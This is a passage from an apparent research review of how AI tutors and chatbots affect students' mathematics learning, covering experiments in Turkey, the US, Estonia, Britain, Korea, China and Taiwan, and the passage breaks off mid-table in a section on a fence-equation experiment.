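The most direct test compares students taught by an AI tutor with students taught by a person. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 1 December 2026) announced a study which found that AI tutors work quickly and mostly get the mathematics right, but one-to-one teaching by a person is more effective. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reports that an AI tool in the study struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers also warned that the evidence for AI tutors is lacking, as the British government plans to offer them to disadvantaged students. The results on error location would lead one to expect this combination of accurate mathematics and weak feedback.

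A separate trial at the University of Cambridge shows in more detail where a human tutor has the advantage. Researchers led by Megan Ennion, a doctoral student, randomly assigned 16- to 18-year-olds at one English college to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a teacher working one to one, or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. The students worked on hard mathematics questions in two 20-minute rounds. The AI tutor and the teacher gave prompts but not answers. The analysis covered the answers of 149 students, according to Xinhua's report on the trial (2026).

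The students with a teacher solved the most questions, and their sense of how hard the work was fell the most between rounds. Those with the AI tutor reported putting in more effort in the second round than those with the teacher. Afterwards, 5.8% of the teacher's students said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of the AI tutor's and 32% of those who had only the search engine. The three groups were about equally willing to take on harder questions later. Ennion interprets the results to mean that the AI tutor helped students keep going, while the teacher was better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. But the trial was one short session in a single college, and the questions were harder than school word problems.

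*StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring among 2,383 participants preparing for questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. However, *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) calls the evidence for tutors that withhold answers "modest at best". People preparing for a graduate exam can often say what confuses them, but a ten-year-old like Leo, who is sure that "more" means add, can't explain his mistake, so his tutor has to infer it from three lines of arithmetic.

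## What happens to learning when students can ask a chatbot for the answer?

Students who can ask a chatbot for the answer get more practice problems right, but in several experiments they did worse than other students when they later had to work alone. The loss seems to come mainly from asking for the answer before trying the problem. Students who ask for hints, or who read a solution after making their own attempt, may lose little or nothing.

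### An experiment in a Turkish high school

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). It reports an experiment from the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school. The experiment's four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

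In each session, the teacher went over a topic the class had already studied and solved an example or two on the board. The students then worked on practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

Only the practice differed between classes. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three groups:

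- The textbook group had their notes and textbook and no devices.
- The plain-chat group had laptops with a chat window running GPT-4. The model's hidden instructions contained the problem and told it to tutor the student and follow the student's requests.
- The hints group had the same chat window, but the instructions also contained the teachers' solution and a list of common mistakes, and told the model never to give the full solution.

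In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. In the hints group, the model was supposed to ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student said the slope was 2, the model was supposed to warn that the equation was not yet in the form y = mx + c. A student in the plain-chat group could type "what is the answer" and get a full solution.

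| Group | Practice score, with help | Exam score, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chat | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

On the practice problems, the plain-chat group scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and the hints group scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain-chat group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the hints group scored about the same. Scores are out of 100, and the two chat groups' scores are adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

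The 17% loss equals 5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD. In a simpler comparison of average scores, which the researchers had planned in advance, the loss was 3.5 points. The hints group scored much higher in practice but showed no detectable extra learning on the exam.

### What the students typed

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* analyzes the students' messages. In the first session, 38% of the plain-chat group's opening messages were copies of the question, 29% were requests for the answer, and only 8% were requests for help. That group's pattern was much the same in the fourth session, but by then the hints group most often opened with their own attempt, such as "the answer is 456".

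When the researchers asked GPT-4 "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time and miscalculated 8% of the time. Students might therefore have done badly on the exam because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether students had learned wrong methods from the chatbot by matching each exam problem with the practice problem it resembled. If they had, the plain-chat group's exam scores should have dropped most on problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong. GPT-4's wrong methods lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores for the matching exam problems. The researchers concluded that students had mostly copied the answers, right or wrong, and used the chatbot as a "crutch".

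### How an answer replaces practice

One of the ninth-grade practice problems shows what a student misses by copying the answer. Alice practises the piano every 12 days and Bob practises the violin every 18 days. Their first sessions fall on the same Tuesday. On what day of the week is their fourth joint session?

A student who pictures the two calendars can see that Alice and Bob practise on the same day every 36 days, because 36 is the smallest number that both 12 and 18 divide. The Tuesday is the first joint session, so the fourth comes three intervals later, after 3 × 36 = 108 days. That is 15 weeks and 3 days, so the answer is Friday.

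The exam had a similar problem about two school clubs, one that meets every 6 days and one that meets every 8. The first day they both meet is a Thursday, and the question asks for the weekday of the tenth such day. The clubs coincide every 24 days, and there are nine gaps between the first and tenth times, so the answer is 216 days later, a Wednesday. Knowing that the earlier answer was Friday doesn't help. A student who remembers only that the solution multiplied two numbers may work out 10 × 24 = 240 and answer Saturday.

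The loss probably happens in this order:

1. The student pastes the problem into the chatbot, and the answer arrives before the student has tried anything.
2. The student never builds a situation model, here the two calendars, and never has to choose an operation.
3. Without an attempt, the student has no mistake to notice. Someone who had counted four gaps could have found out why there are three.
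4. The solution is easy to follow, and the page is complete. The student takes this for being able to solve the problem.
5. The exam requires the steps that the student skipped.

The experiment recorded what students typed and how they scored, but not what they pictured, so the second and third steps are an interpretation. The fourth step has better evidence.

### Why students don't notice the loss

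After each exam, the students in Turkey answered a short survey. The plain-chat group scored lower than the textbook group but did not rate their own learning or performance lower. The hints group rated their performance higher than the textbook group did, although the two groups' scores were about the same. The researchers also asked how much of the 30-minute exam students would give up to use a chatbot. The plain-chat group offered about 2 minutes more than the textbook group, and the hints group nearly 4 minutes more.

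A small comparison at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found a similar gap between confidence and results. In an economics course, one section of 29 students could use AI, with guidance, and another section of 28 could not. The students with AI were more confident and engaged, but their exam scores were not measurably different. A school that judges a chatbot by asking students whether it helped may therefore get a misleadingly positive answer.

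### When the chatbot is always right

The Turkish experiment took place in one school with a 2023 model, and students took the exam straight after practising. "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering", co-author Alp Sungu told Dolan (2026) in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. Today's models solve nearly all standard school problems, so it matters whether students still learn less when the chatbot's answers are correct.

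*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could get the correct answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

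The first experiment may have kept more weak participants in the AI group, because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and participants with a chatbot could meet that threshold by copying. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took first without AI. The gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, or 0.2 SD, about the same size as in Turkey.

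The second experiment also asked participants how they had used the chatbot:

| How participants worked | Share of AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Had the chatbot but said they did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no chatbot | – | 77% | 7% |

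All four groups had done about equally well on the first test, and the participants who asked for hints ended up doing about as well as the control group. This fits the idea that the harm comes from getting answers. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who chose hints may have cared more about the problems to begin with.

The evidence on persistence is weaker. In the second experiment as a whole, the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. It was larger in the first experiment and in the third, which used reading questions (8% against 1%). Participants were also paid the same whatever they answered, whereas students in school lose marks for skipping questions.

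Grace Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After getting answers in seconds, a few minutes of work on a fraction can feel unusually long, which makes it more tempting to ask the chatbot again. People who rarely work without help also don't find out what they can do on their own. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect fades by the next day or builds up over a school year.

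### Word problems since ChatGPT

Most of the Turkish problems were formal exercises, and the fraction problems had no story. The closest evidence on word problems comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared word problems with graphing problems in the platform's records from 2015 to 2025. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but a chatbot is much less convenient for graphing problems, which students answer by moving parts of a graph on the screen.

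After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, students spent less and less time on word problems, while time on graphing problems stayed about the same. By late 2025 the relative drop was 31% among high-school students, 27% among college students and 9% among middle-school students. Fifth graders showed no detectable change, perhaps because younger children do less of their work alone. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the older students went from about four minutes a problem to less than three.

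The researchers then looked at the placement tests that colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. After 2022, students sped up on word problems in unsupervised tests but not in supervised ones. In the supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graphing problems. If students had been getting 80% of word problems right, a fall of that size would leave 75%. FutureEd describes a larger drop in the raw scores, from about 80% to about 60%. In the unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%, presumably because some students used a chatbot.

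This pattern is hard to explain without AI. A general decline in students' mathematics should have affected graphing problems too, and a real improvement in their speed should have shown up under supervision. But Rismanchian and colleagues could not see whether any student used a chatbot. The study times and test scores also came from different groups of students, so the study, unlike the experiments, can't show that the students who hurried were the ones who later got the answers wrong. The 25% estimate is uncertain too, as the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44%.

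### The Maryland trial

A trial at the University of Maryland followed whole courses for a semester. The university had built an AI assistant and wanted to test it before offering it to all 40,000 students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). In autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses, in subjects from English to biology.

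In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, a study of 2,379 students, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report worse outcomes with the tutor. In courses where only some sections had the tutor, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in those sections, and activity on the course website was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the tutor, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The estimated losses were larger among students who were the first in their family to go to college.

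Although this resembles the Turkish result on a larger scale, the whole loss of 0.37 SD could not plausibly have fallen on the students who used the assistant. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only 15% of the students in the study used it. Those students would have had to lose about 2.5 SD on average, which would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Even if the 15% is a share of all students, including those without access, and about 30% of those with access used the assistant, users would have had to lose more than 1 SD on average.

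Copied answers therefore can't explain most of the Maryland result. Professors who had the assistant may have run their courses differently, or students may have behaved differently because they knew help was available. With only 30 professors, the two groups may also have differed by chance. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls the study important but questions its obvious interpretation. The university has still not released the assistant more widely.

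### When seeing a solution helps

Students can learn from a chatbot's worked solutions, as they do from a textbook's. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people studied mathematics with help from ChatGPT, from human tutors or with no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's worked solutions and by 1.85% with no help. The gains from ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help did not differ significantly. However, it is easy to do better than no help. In the Turkish study, even the hints group did no better than the textbook group, which had notes and worked examples.

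The timing of the solution seems to matter. In the fraction experiments, the control group worked on each problem first and saw the correct solution only if their answer was wrong. They later did better than the participants who could ask for the answer at any time, although both groups had seen many correct solutions. A student who has worked out 4 × 36 for Alice and Bob and answered Saturday can look for where the solution differs and ask why it has a 3, while a student who hasn't tried the problem will probably overlook the 3.

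Learning also depends on how students use the time AI saves them. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, and they scored higher on tests taken without AI, immediately and a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But reading may teach most of the content of an essay, whereas the main thing to learn from a word problem is how to work out what to do.

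Teachers can also design the help themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a positive result from 47 courses over three semesters. This contrasts with Maryland's result, though both come from universities. However, in 2026 Springer Nature retracted a widely cited analysis of 51 studies that had found that ChatGPT greatly improves learning, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

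## Do students notice when the model's answer is wrong or unrealistic?

Students often miss a chatbot's mistakes, especially on problems they can't solve themselves. They catch more when they work out their own answer first and expect the chatbot to be wrong sometimes. This may not help on word problems that need realistic thinking, because the student and the chatbot may reach the same routine answer.

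### Wrong suggestions in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19 eight puzzles from the grade 7 and 8 category of the Kangaroo mathematics competition. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students could use ChatGPT's answer or decline it and choose from four others.

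Students adopted 52.1% of the model's wrong answers and rejected 28.5% of its right ones. All but two students adopted at least one wrong answer. When students rejected a wrong answer, they picked a different wrong one about two thirds of the time.

In one puzzle, Tiit thinks his clock is 5 minutes fast, but it is 10 minutes slow. Leo thinks his clock is 10 minutes slow, but it is 5 minutes fast. They look at their clocks at the same moment, and Tiit concludes that it is 12:00. What time does Leo think it is? Tiit's clock must show 12:05, so the true time is 12:15. Leo's clock therefore shows 12:20, and he concludes that it is 12:30.

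In one puzzle, ChatGPT began by saying that Tiit's clock showed 11:55, but then he would have thought it was slow, not fast. Half of the students used ChatGPT's answer, and only one solved the puzzle. In another solution, ChatGPT concluded that an object weighed −200 grams. Puppart (2025) argues in the thesis on this experiment, *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, that students could have caught such errors without being able to solve the puzzles. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the students would have made alone.

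Before the puzzles, 19 randomly chosen students read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. This lesson took 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

| What students read | Wrong answers they used | Right answers they used |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson on ChatGPT's limits | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| General introduction | 55.9% | 80.9% |

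The difference in wrong answers could easily be due to chance, while the difference in right answers was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students warier of ChatGPT in general, but no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

A longer lesson with practice may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in a French school, where students aged 13 to 15 practised judging a chatbot's replies and improving their own questions. Two days later, these students and a comparison group solved six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

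Workshop students accepted 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% in the comparison group, but both groups accepted a similar share of the good ones. When workshop students did use a poor question, they followed it up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They also judged the chatbot's replies more accurately. However, classes were assigned to the workshop by the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand.

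### Children and a robot in Britain

Much younger pupils did better in *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, a study by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues. In 2023 the researchers took a humanoid robot called Pepper into an English primary school, where it asked 77 pupils aged about 7 to 11 questions from the Year 3 curriculum. GPT-3.5 had generated the robot's responses, and half of those in each session contained a mistake in the answer or the explanation. Pupils wrote down their own answer, heard the robot's, and rated it on a row of five faces. After each mistake, the robot apologised and gave the correct answer.

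Pupils recognised 72% of the wrong answers and 76.5% of the right ones. The counts in the study's charts suggest that they did this largely by comparing the robot's answer with their own:

| Robot's answer | Correct judgments when the pupil's own answer was right | Correct judgments when the pupil's own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 81% | 64% |
| Right | 93% | 41% |

Pupils who had made a mistake judged the robot's correct answers to be wrong slightly more often than right, so some of the successes in the first row are probably luck. For example, if the answer is 14, a child who wrote 12 can reject the robot's answer of 15 without understanding the question.

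### Weaker students and false answers

In the working paper *From Helping Hand to Stumbling Block*, Kim and Moon (2024) report an experiment with 349 students at two Korean universities. They randomly assigned some students to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, while the others could use the internet but not ChatGPT. The students with ChatGPT scored significantly lower on a 20-minute mathematics test.

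Kim and Moon argue that weaker students could not tell ChatGPT's plausible wrong answers from correct ones. They inferred this from test scores and did not record whether students noticed mistakes. In support, they show a reply in which ChatGPT set out the right steps but gave the wrong result.

A wrong answer can pass a check, as one of the test questions shows. Someone spends 6,600 won on kiwis at 300 won each and apples at 700 won each, and buys more than one of each. The task is to find the largest number of pieces of fruit they could have bought. Suppose a chatbot answers 14, made up of 8 kiwis and 6 apples. These cost 2,400 + 4,200 = 6,600 won, so a student who only adds up the bill will accept the answer. But 15 kiwis and 3 apples also cost 6,600 won, and that makes 18.

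### Why the results differ

Age can't be the main explanation, since the youngest participants did best. The difficulty of the questions probably matters more. The British pupils answered about 60% of their questions correctly, so they often had a correct answer of their own to compare with the robot's. In Estonia, only 15% of attempts at the four puzzles with wrong suggestions ended in the right answer, although we can't tell whether students who adopted a suggestion could have solved the puzzle alone.

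The British pupils also had to commit to an answer before they heard the robot's, and they soon learned that it made mistakes. The Estonian students saw ChatGPT's solution together with the puzzle. The researchers had told them the study was about motivation, so the students did not know that half of the solutions were wrong.

However, expecting errors is not enough when the material is new. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025) describes an experiment by Tiffany Li's team, in which 177 college students and other adults learned introductory statistics with a chatbot whose replies contained planted errors. Participants had a textbook, a search engine, a button for reporting problems and a small bonus for using it, but their chance of reporting an error was only about 15%. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems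 right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who did not. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't work for beginners who have few beliefs about the subject or mistaken ones.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study, found that students working on quiz problems with ChatGPT ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 46 cases, but followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only 13. The researchers concluded that the students were thinking critically and did not over-rely on the chatbot. But if ChatGPT was usually right, students had few wrong suggestions to follow, and 13 cases could still be a large share of its mistakes.

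### Why a quick, fluent answer persuades

Puppart's thesis suggests that people assume ChatGPT probably understands a solution if it can explain it in detail, a rule that works fairly well for judging other people. But a language model can explain a wrong answer in just as much detail, without the hesitation that would warn a listener. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, note that most public chatbots give confident, eloquent replies by default, even when they are making things up. Steven Shaw, who studies how people reason with AI, told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that chatbots also rarely say a subject is outside their area.

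Students accept wrong answers partly because checking takes much longer than accepting. The Estonian students who spent longer deciding on the wrong suggestions adopted fewer of them, but this correlation doesn't show that slowing students down would help.

A ready answer can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers had chosen questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without the chatbot and 6% when they could consult it. In another, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and cut accuracy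 from 28% to 10%. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones made people consult the chatbot a little less, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

### Why fewer mistakes may mean less checking

Suppose a student needs two minutes to check an answer and always catches a mistake. If half of the answers are wrong, the student finds one mistake for every 4 minutes of checking, on average. If 2% are wrong, finding one takes 100 minutes, and most students will reasonably stop long before that. Some tutoring systems now make even fewer errors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors who supervised Google's LearnLM found factual errors in 5 of its 3,617 draft messages, or about one in 720.

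Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They gave 252 learners mathematics problems. Some learners got feedback that was always right, wrong half of the time or always wrong, and others got none. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still learned more than those who got none, apparently because they noticed the errors and spent longer thinking. Those whose feedback was wrong half of the time did not improve significantly. Occasional errors may therefore do more harm than constant ones, because learners go on trusting the feedback. But the researchers tested no error rates between 0% and 50%, so it is not known how closely students would check a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time.

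### When the student and the model make the same mistake

Comparing answers helped the British pupils because their mistakes often differed from the robot's, but a student and a chatbot are likely to make the same mistake on a problematic word problem.

In the rope problem, 12 ÷ 1.5 gives 8 pieces, but the man needs at least 9 because the knots use up some rope. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the models missed this in 24 of 25 attempts.

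A student called Mia divides and gets 8, then asks a chatbot, which also gives 8. On a standard problem, this agreement would be good evidence that 8 is right. If Mia solves 80% of such problems, the chatbot solves 98%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 78.4% of the time and both are wrong 0.4% of the time. So when they agree, the answer is right more than 99% of the time.

The rope problem reverses this. Suppose one student in ten thinks of the knots, and the chatbot does one time in 25, as in the evaluation. Both will say 8 in 86.4% of cases, and both will allow for the knots in 0.4%, so when they agree, they are wrong more than 99 times in 100. Checking the multiplication won't help Mia, since 8 × 1.5 is 12, and neither will asking a classmate who also divided. She has to picture the man tying the pieces together, which is the step she skipped.

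Models sometimes mark correct answers wrong. For example, a student might write "at least 9, because of the knots", and the chatbot might tell him that the answer is 8. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of model-written feedback on statistics exams, describes a model marking €0.30 wrong when the answer key said 30 cents. The researchers expect most students to notice such an error, but warn that it could mislead those who are unsure.

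Jonas may well be unsure, because he has to decide both whether he is right about rope and whether knots count in a mathematics lesson. If he already suspects that everyday knowledge doesn't belong in school problems, the chatbot's correction will reinforce that suspicion. He might then leave the knots out next time, even without a chatbot.

Problems with no answer carry a similar risk. A student who would have said that nobody can work out the captain's age from the number of sheep may accept a number from a chatbot, much as people stopped saying "I don't know" about films.

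It is plausible that a chatbot's routine answers make students less realistic, but no published experiment seems to have tested this. The nearest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which gave adults puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Gizmodo, a technology news site, gives an example: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time.

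In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When participants consulted it and it gave the wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

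Shaw and Nave's participants were adults, and each puzzle had one undisputed answer. Students may defer even more on word problems, where the routine answer is also what they think the teacher wants. But the results also suggest that a chatbot that mentions the knots could lead many students to the realistic answer. Newer models take the situation into account more often than older ones. Students who accept the realistic answer without picturing the rope would still be skipping the same step as Mia.

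## Does help from a model teach students to set up word problems?

Help from a model can teach students to set up word problems a little better, according to the one careful experiment on the question. Adults who were questioned by a chatbot after each mistake later wrote better equations for closely related problems than adults who read an explanation, but they did no better on less similar problems. The studies with children are weaker, and none seems to have tested problems that need real-world judgement.

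Many studies examine how language models solve word problems, but only a handful have used a model to teach word problems and then tested the students. Research on AI tutors in general has a similar gap. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports that many studies judge the quality of a tutor's teaching, but far fewer measure what students learn, and fewer still check whether students can apply it to new problems or remember it later.

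Three studies set out to compare students with and without a model's help. One was in a school in China, one in a school in Taiwan, and one online with American adults. Only the online study assigned participants at random. There may be others, because new tools for children keep appearing. For example, *Design and evaluation of ChatGPT-MWPS* (Liu, Keane and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for primary pupils. *ParaTutor* (2026) supports parents who help their children with mathematics, and *Peers4U* (2026) gave 22 children virtual classmates to learn mathematics with.

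### Worked solutions for a class in China

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a generative AI enabled learning environment for mathematics word problem solving*, built a system on GPT-4 for fifth-graders at a public school in Guangdong province. It works like this:

1. The pupil types in a word problem or asks for help with one that is already in the system.
2. The software cleans up the text and sends it to GPT-4, with instructions to write like a primary school teacher and keep to fifth-grade mathematics.
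3. GPT-4 writes a solution in steps, and the software checks the language and stores the solution.
4. The pupil can ask for other methods, up to three in all, and compare them.

For the problem about Anna's 12 stickers, a pupil would see why Ben has 12 − 4 = 8 stickers, and perhaps a second method that starts from a drawing. The design doesn't require the pupil to try the problem first, so the model can set up the whole problem.

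One class of 52 pupils had a 10-minute introduction and then used the system for 40 minutes on 12 problems. Another class of 52 spent 40 minutes on the same problems without help. The average score of the pupils who used the system rose from 56.4 before the session to 72.6 after it, a gain of about one standard deviation.

This gain is weak evidence of learning. Liu, Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that the class with the system improved significantly more than the other class, but they report no scores for the other class. They don't make clear whether pupils took the final test without the system. If pupils had its help, the 16 extra points may only reflect GPT-4's ability to solve fifth-grade problems. The spread of scores narrowed from 24 points to 17, which the researchers took as a sign of more stable learning, but it would also narrow if weaker pupils copied the solutions.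 The researchers removed three pupils with unusual final scores, which raised the average if those scores were low.

The findings on attitudes have a similar problem. Only the pupils who used the system answered the 29 questions about interest, and only once, afterwards. Those who found the system more valuable were also more interested in using it, but this can't show that the system made anyone more interested in mathematics. The software saved what each pupil asked, which could have shown whether they wanted hints or answers, but the study does not analyse those records.

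### Correcting GPT-4's solutions in Taiwan

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing students' authentic mathematical problem-solving skills and confidence through error analysis*, used a model's mistakes as teaching material. They took problems about everyday situations, such as shopping, sport and health, from Taiwanese collections. GPT-4 got about 40% right in a trial of ten of these problems, so pupils would have plenty of mistakes to find.

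The study involved two fifth-grade classes with the same teacher. Over ten weeks, the 28 pupils in one class regularly asked GPT-4 to solve a problem and then checked its solution line by line. They ticked the steps they thought were right, corrected the wrong ones and put a question mark beside anything they didn't understand. They explained the solution to one another in groups of three or four and agreed on the mistakes. Some groups then presented their conclusions to the class. The 31 pupils in the other class solved the same problems alone, shared their solutions and listened to the teacher's explanation.

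| Pupils | Class | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Corrected GPT-4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| All | Usual lessons | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Weaker half | Corrected GPT-4 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Weaker half | Usual lessons | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Both classes improved. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, the difference between the whole classes on the final test was not statistically significant (p = .069), although they write in their abstract that the class that corrected GPT-4 did significantly better. The difference was significant among the weaker pupils, but the weaker pupils in the GPT-4 class had also started slightly ahead. On a confidence scale from 9 to 36, the GPT-4 class rose from 23.1 to 26.9, while the other class fell from 22.3 to 21.2.

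The improvement may have come as much from the group work as from GPT-4, since the other class did not spend its lessons explaining solutions in small groups. One pupil said they noticed errors in GPT-4's solutions only after a classmate pointed them out. According to the researchers, weaker pupils still relied heavily on the teacher and their classmates even after reading GPT-4's explanations. A teacher who wants to repeat the activity today would probably have to ask the model for wrong solutions, because current models make far fewer mistakes on such problems.

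### An experiment with fences

The best evidence on setting up problems comes from *Turning Errors into Successes*, in which Michael Asher, Meng Cao and Paulo Carvalho of Carnegie Mellon University report a 2026 experiment. They recruited American adults online and first asked them to write an equation for this problem: a farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure beside a straight river, with no fence needed on the river side. The correct equation is x + 2y = 200, where x is the length of the side parallel to the river. The 470 people who got it right were paid and did not continue. The final sample was 400 people who got it wrong, with an average age of about 40.

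These participants practised on three problems and then took a test with harder versions of each. They never had to find x or y, so the experiment measured only whether they could turn a situation into an equation.

| What makes the fence unusual | Equation in practice | Harder version in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A gate that needs no fencing | 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 | Two gates: 2x + 2y − 20 = 500 |
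| Fences that divide the yard | 4x + 2y = 1,600 | Dividers in both directions: 3x + 3y = 1,800 |
| Sides that cost different amounts | 12x + 4y = 600 | Three prices: 16x + 10y = 900 |

Every problem came with a box for sketching the fence and another for the equation. Participants had to attempt each problem before they got any feedback. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four kinds:

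- **Correct equation:** they saw whether they were right and what the correct equation was.
- **General explanation:** they also saw a prewritten explanation and a labelled diagram.
- **Personalised explanation:** after a mistake, they also got two or three sentences from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash about what they had done wrong.
- **Guiding questions:** they chatted with Gemini, which asked questions meant to lead them to the correct equation. If they hadn't reached it after six replies, Gemini told them the answer and explained it.

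### The dog daycare

In one practice problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. A participant in the guiding-questions group wrote x + 2y = 500.

Gemini asked for the perimeter of the rectangle if there were no gate. The participant answered 2x + 2y = 500, so the shape wasn't the difficulty. Gemini then asked how a 10-foot gate would change the amount of fencing. The participant went back to x + 2y = 500 and explained, "we don't need that side so I removed one x". This showed that the participant was picturing a yard with one side completely open, like the farmer's enclosure by the river, instead of a yard with a small gap in one side.

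After a question from Gemini about whether the gate took up the whole side or just a 10-foot section, the participant wrote 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The side with the gate needs x − 10 feet of fencing, so the total is x + (x − 10) + 2y, which simplifies to 2x + 2y − 10.

The participant changed the picture first, then the equation. A student who only saw the correct equation would have had to work out alone where the −10 came from and why the second x was back. But Gemini's last question nearly gave the answer away, because it mentioned subtracting the 10-foot opening. The participant still had to write the equation, but doing so after that hint is weaker evidence of understanding than finding the gap without one.

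Gemini also had a lot of help as the tutor. The researchers gave it the correct equation and an explanation of it, and a separate program decided whether each answer was right, so Gemini only had to work out the person's mistake and choose a question. It also had just one line of algebra to check, while the models that struggled to find students' first errors had to search through multi-step solutions.

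### What the participants learned

Participants in the guiding-questions group made 206 mistakes on the practice problems and corrected 131 of them (64%) during the chat. All 400 participants then took the test without help. Besides the three related questions, the test had two others. One was about a garden beside a wall, which has a missing side like the river problem, and the other combined two missing sides, different prices and a gate. Participants could get partial credit, for example by remembering one of the two gates.

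| Feedback during practice | Minutes of practice | Related questions | Missing side | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 6.8 | 41% | 66% | 46% |
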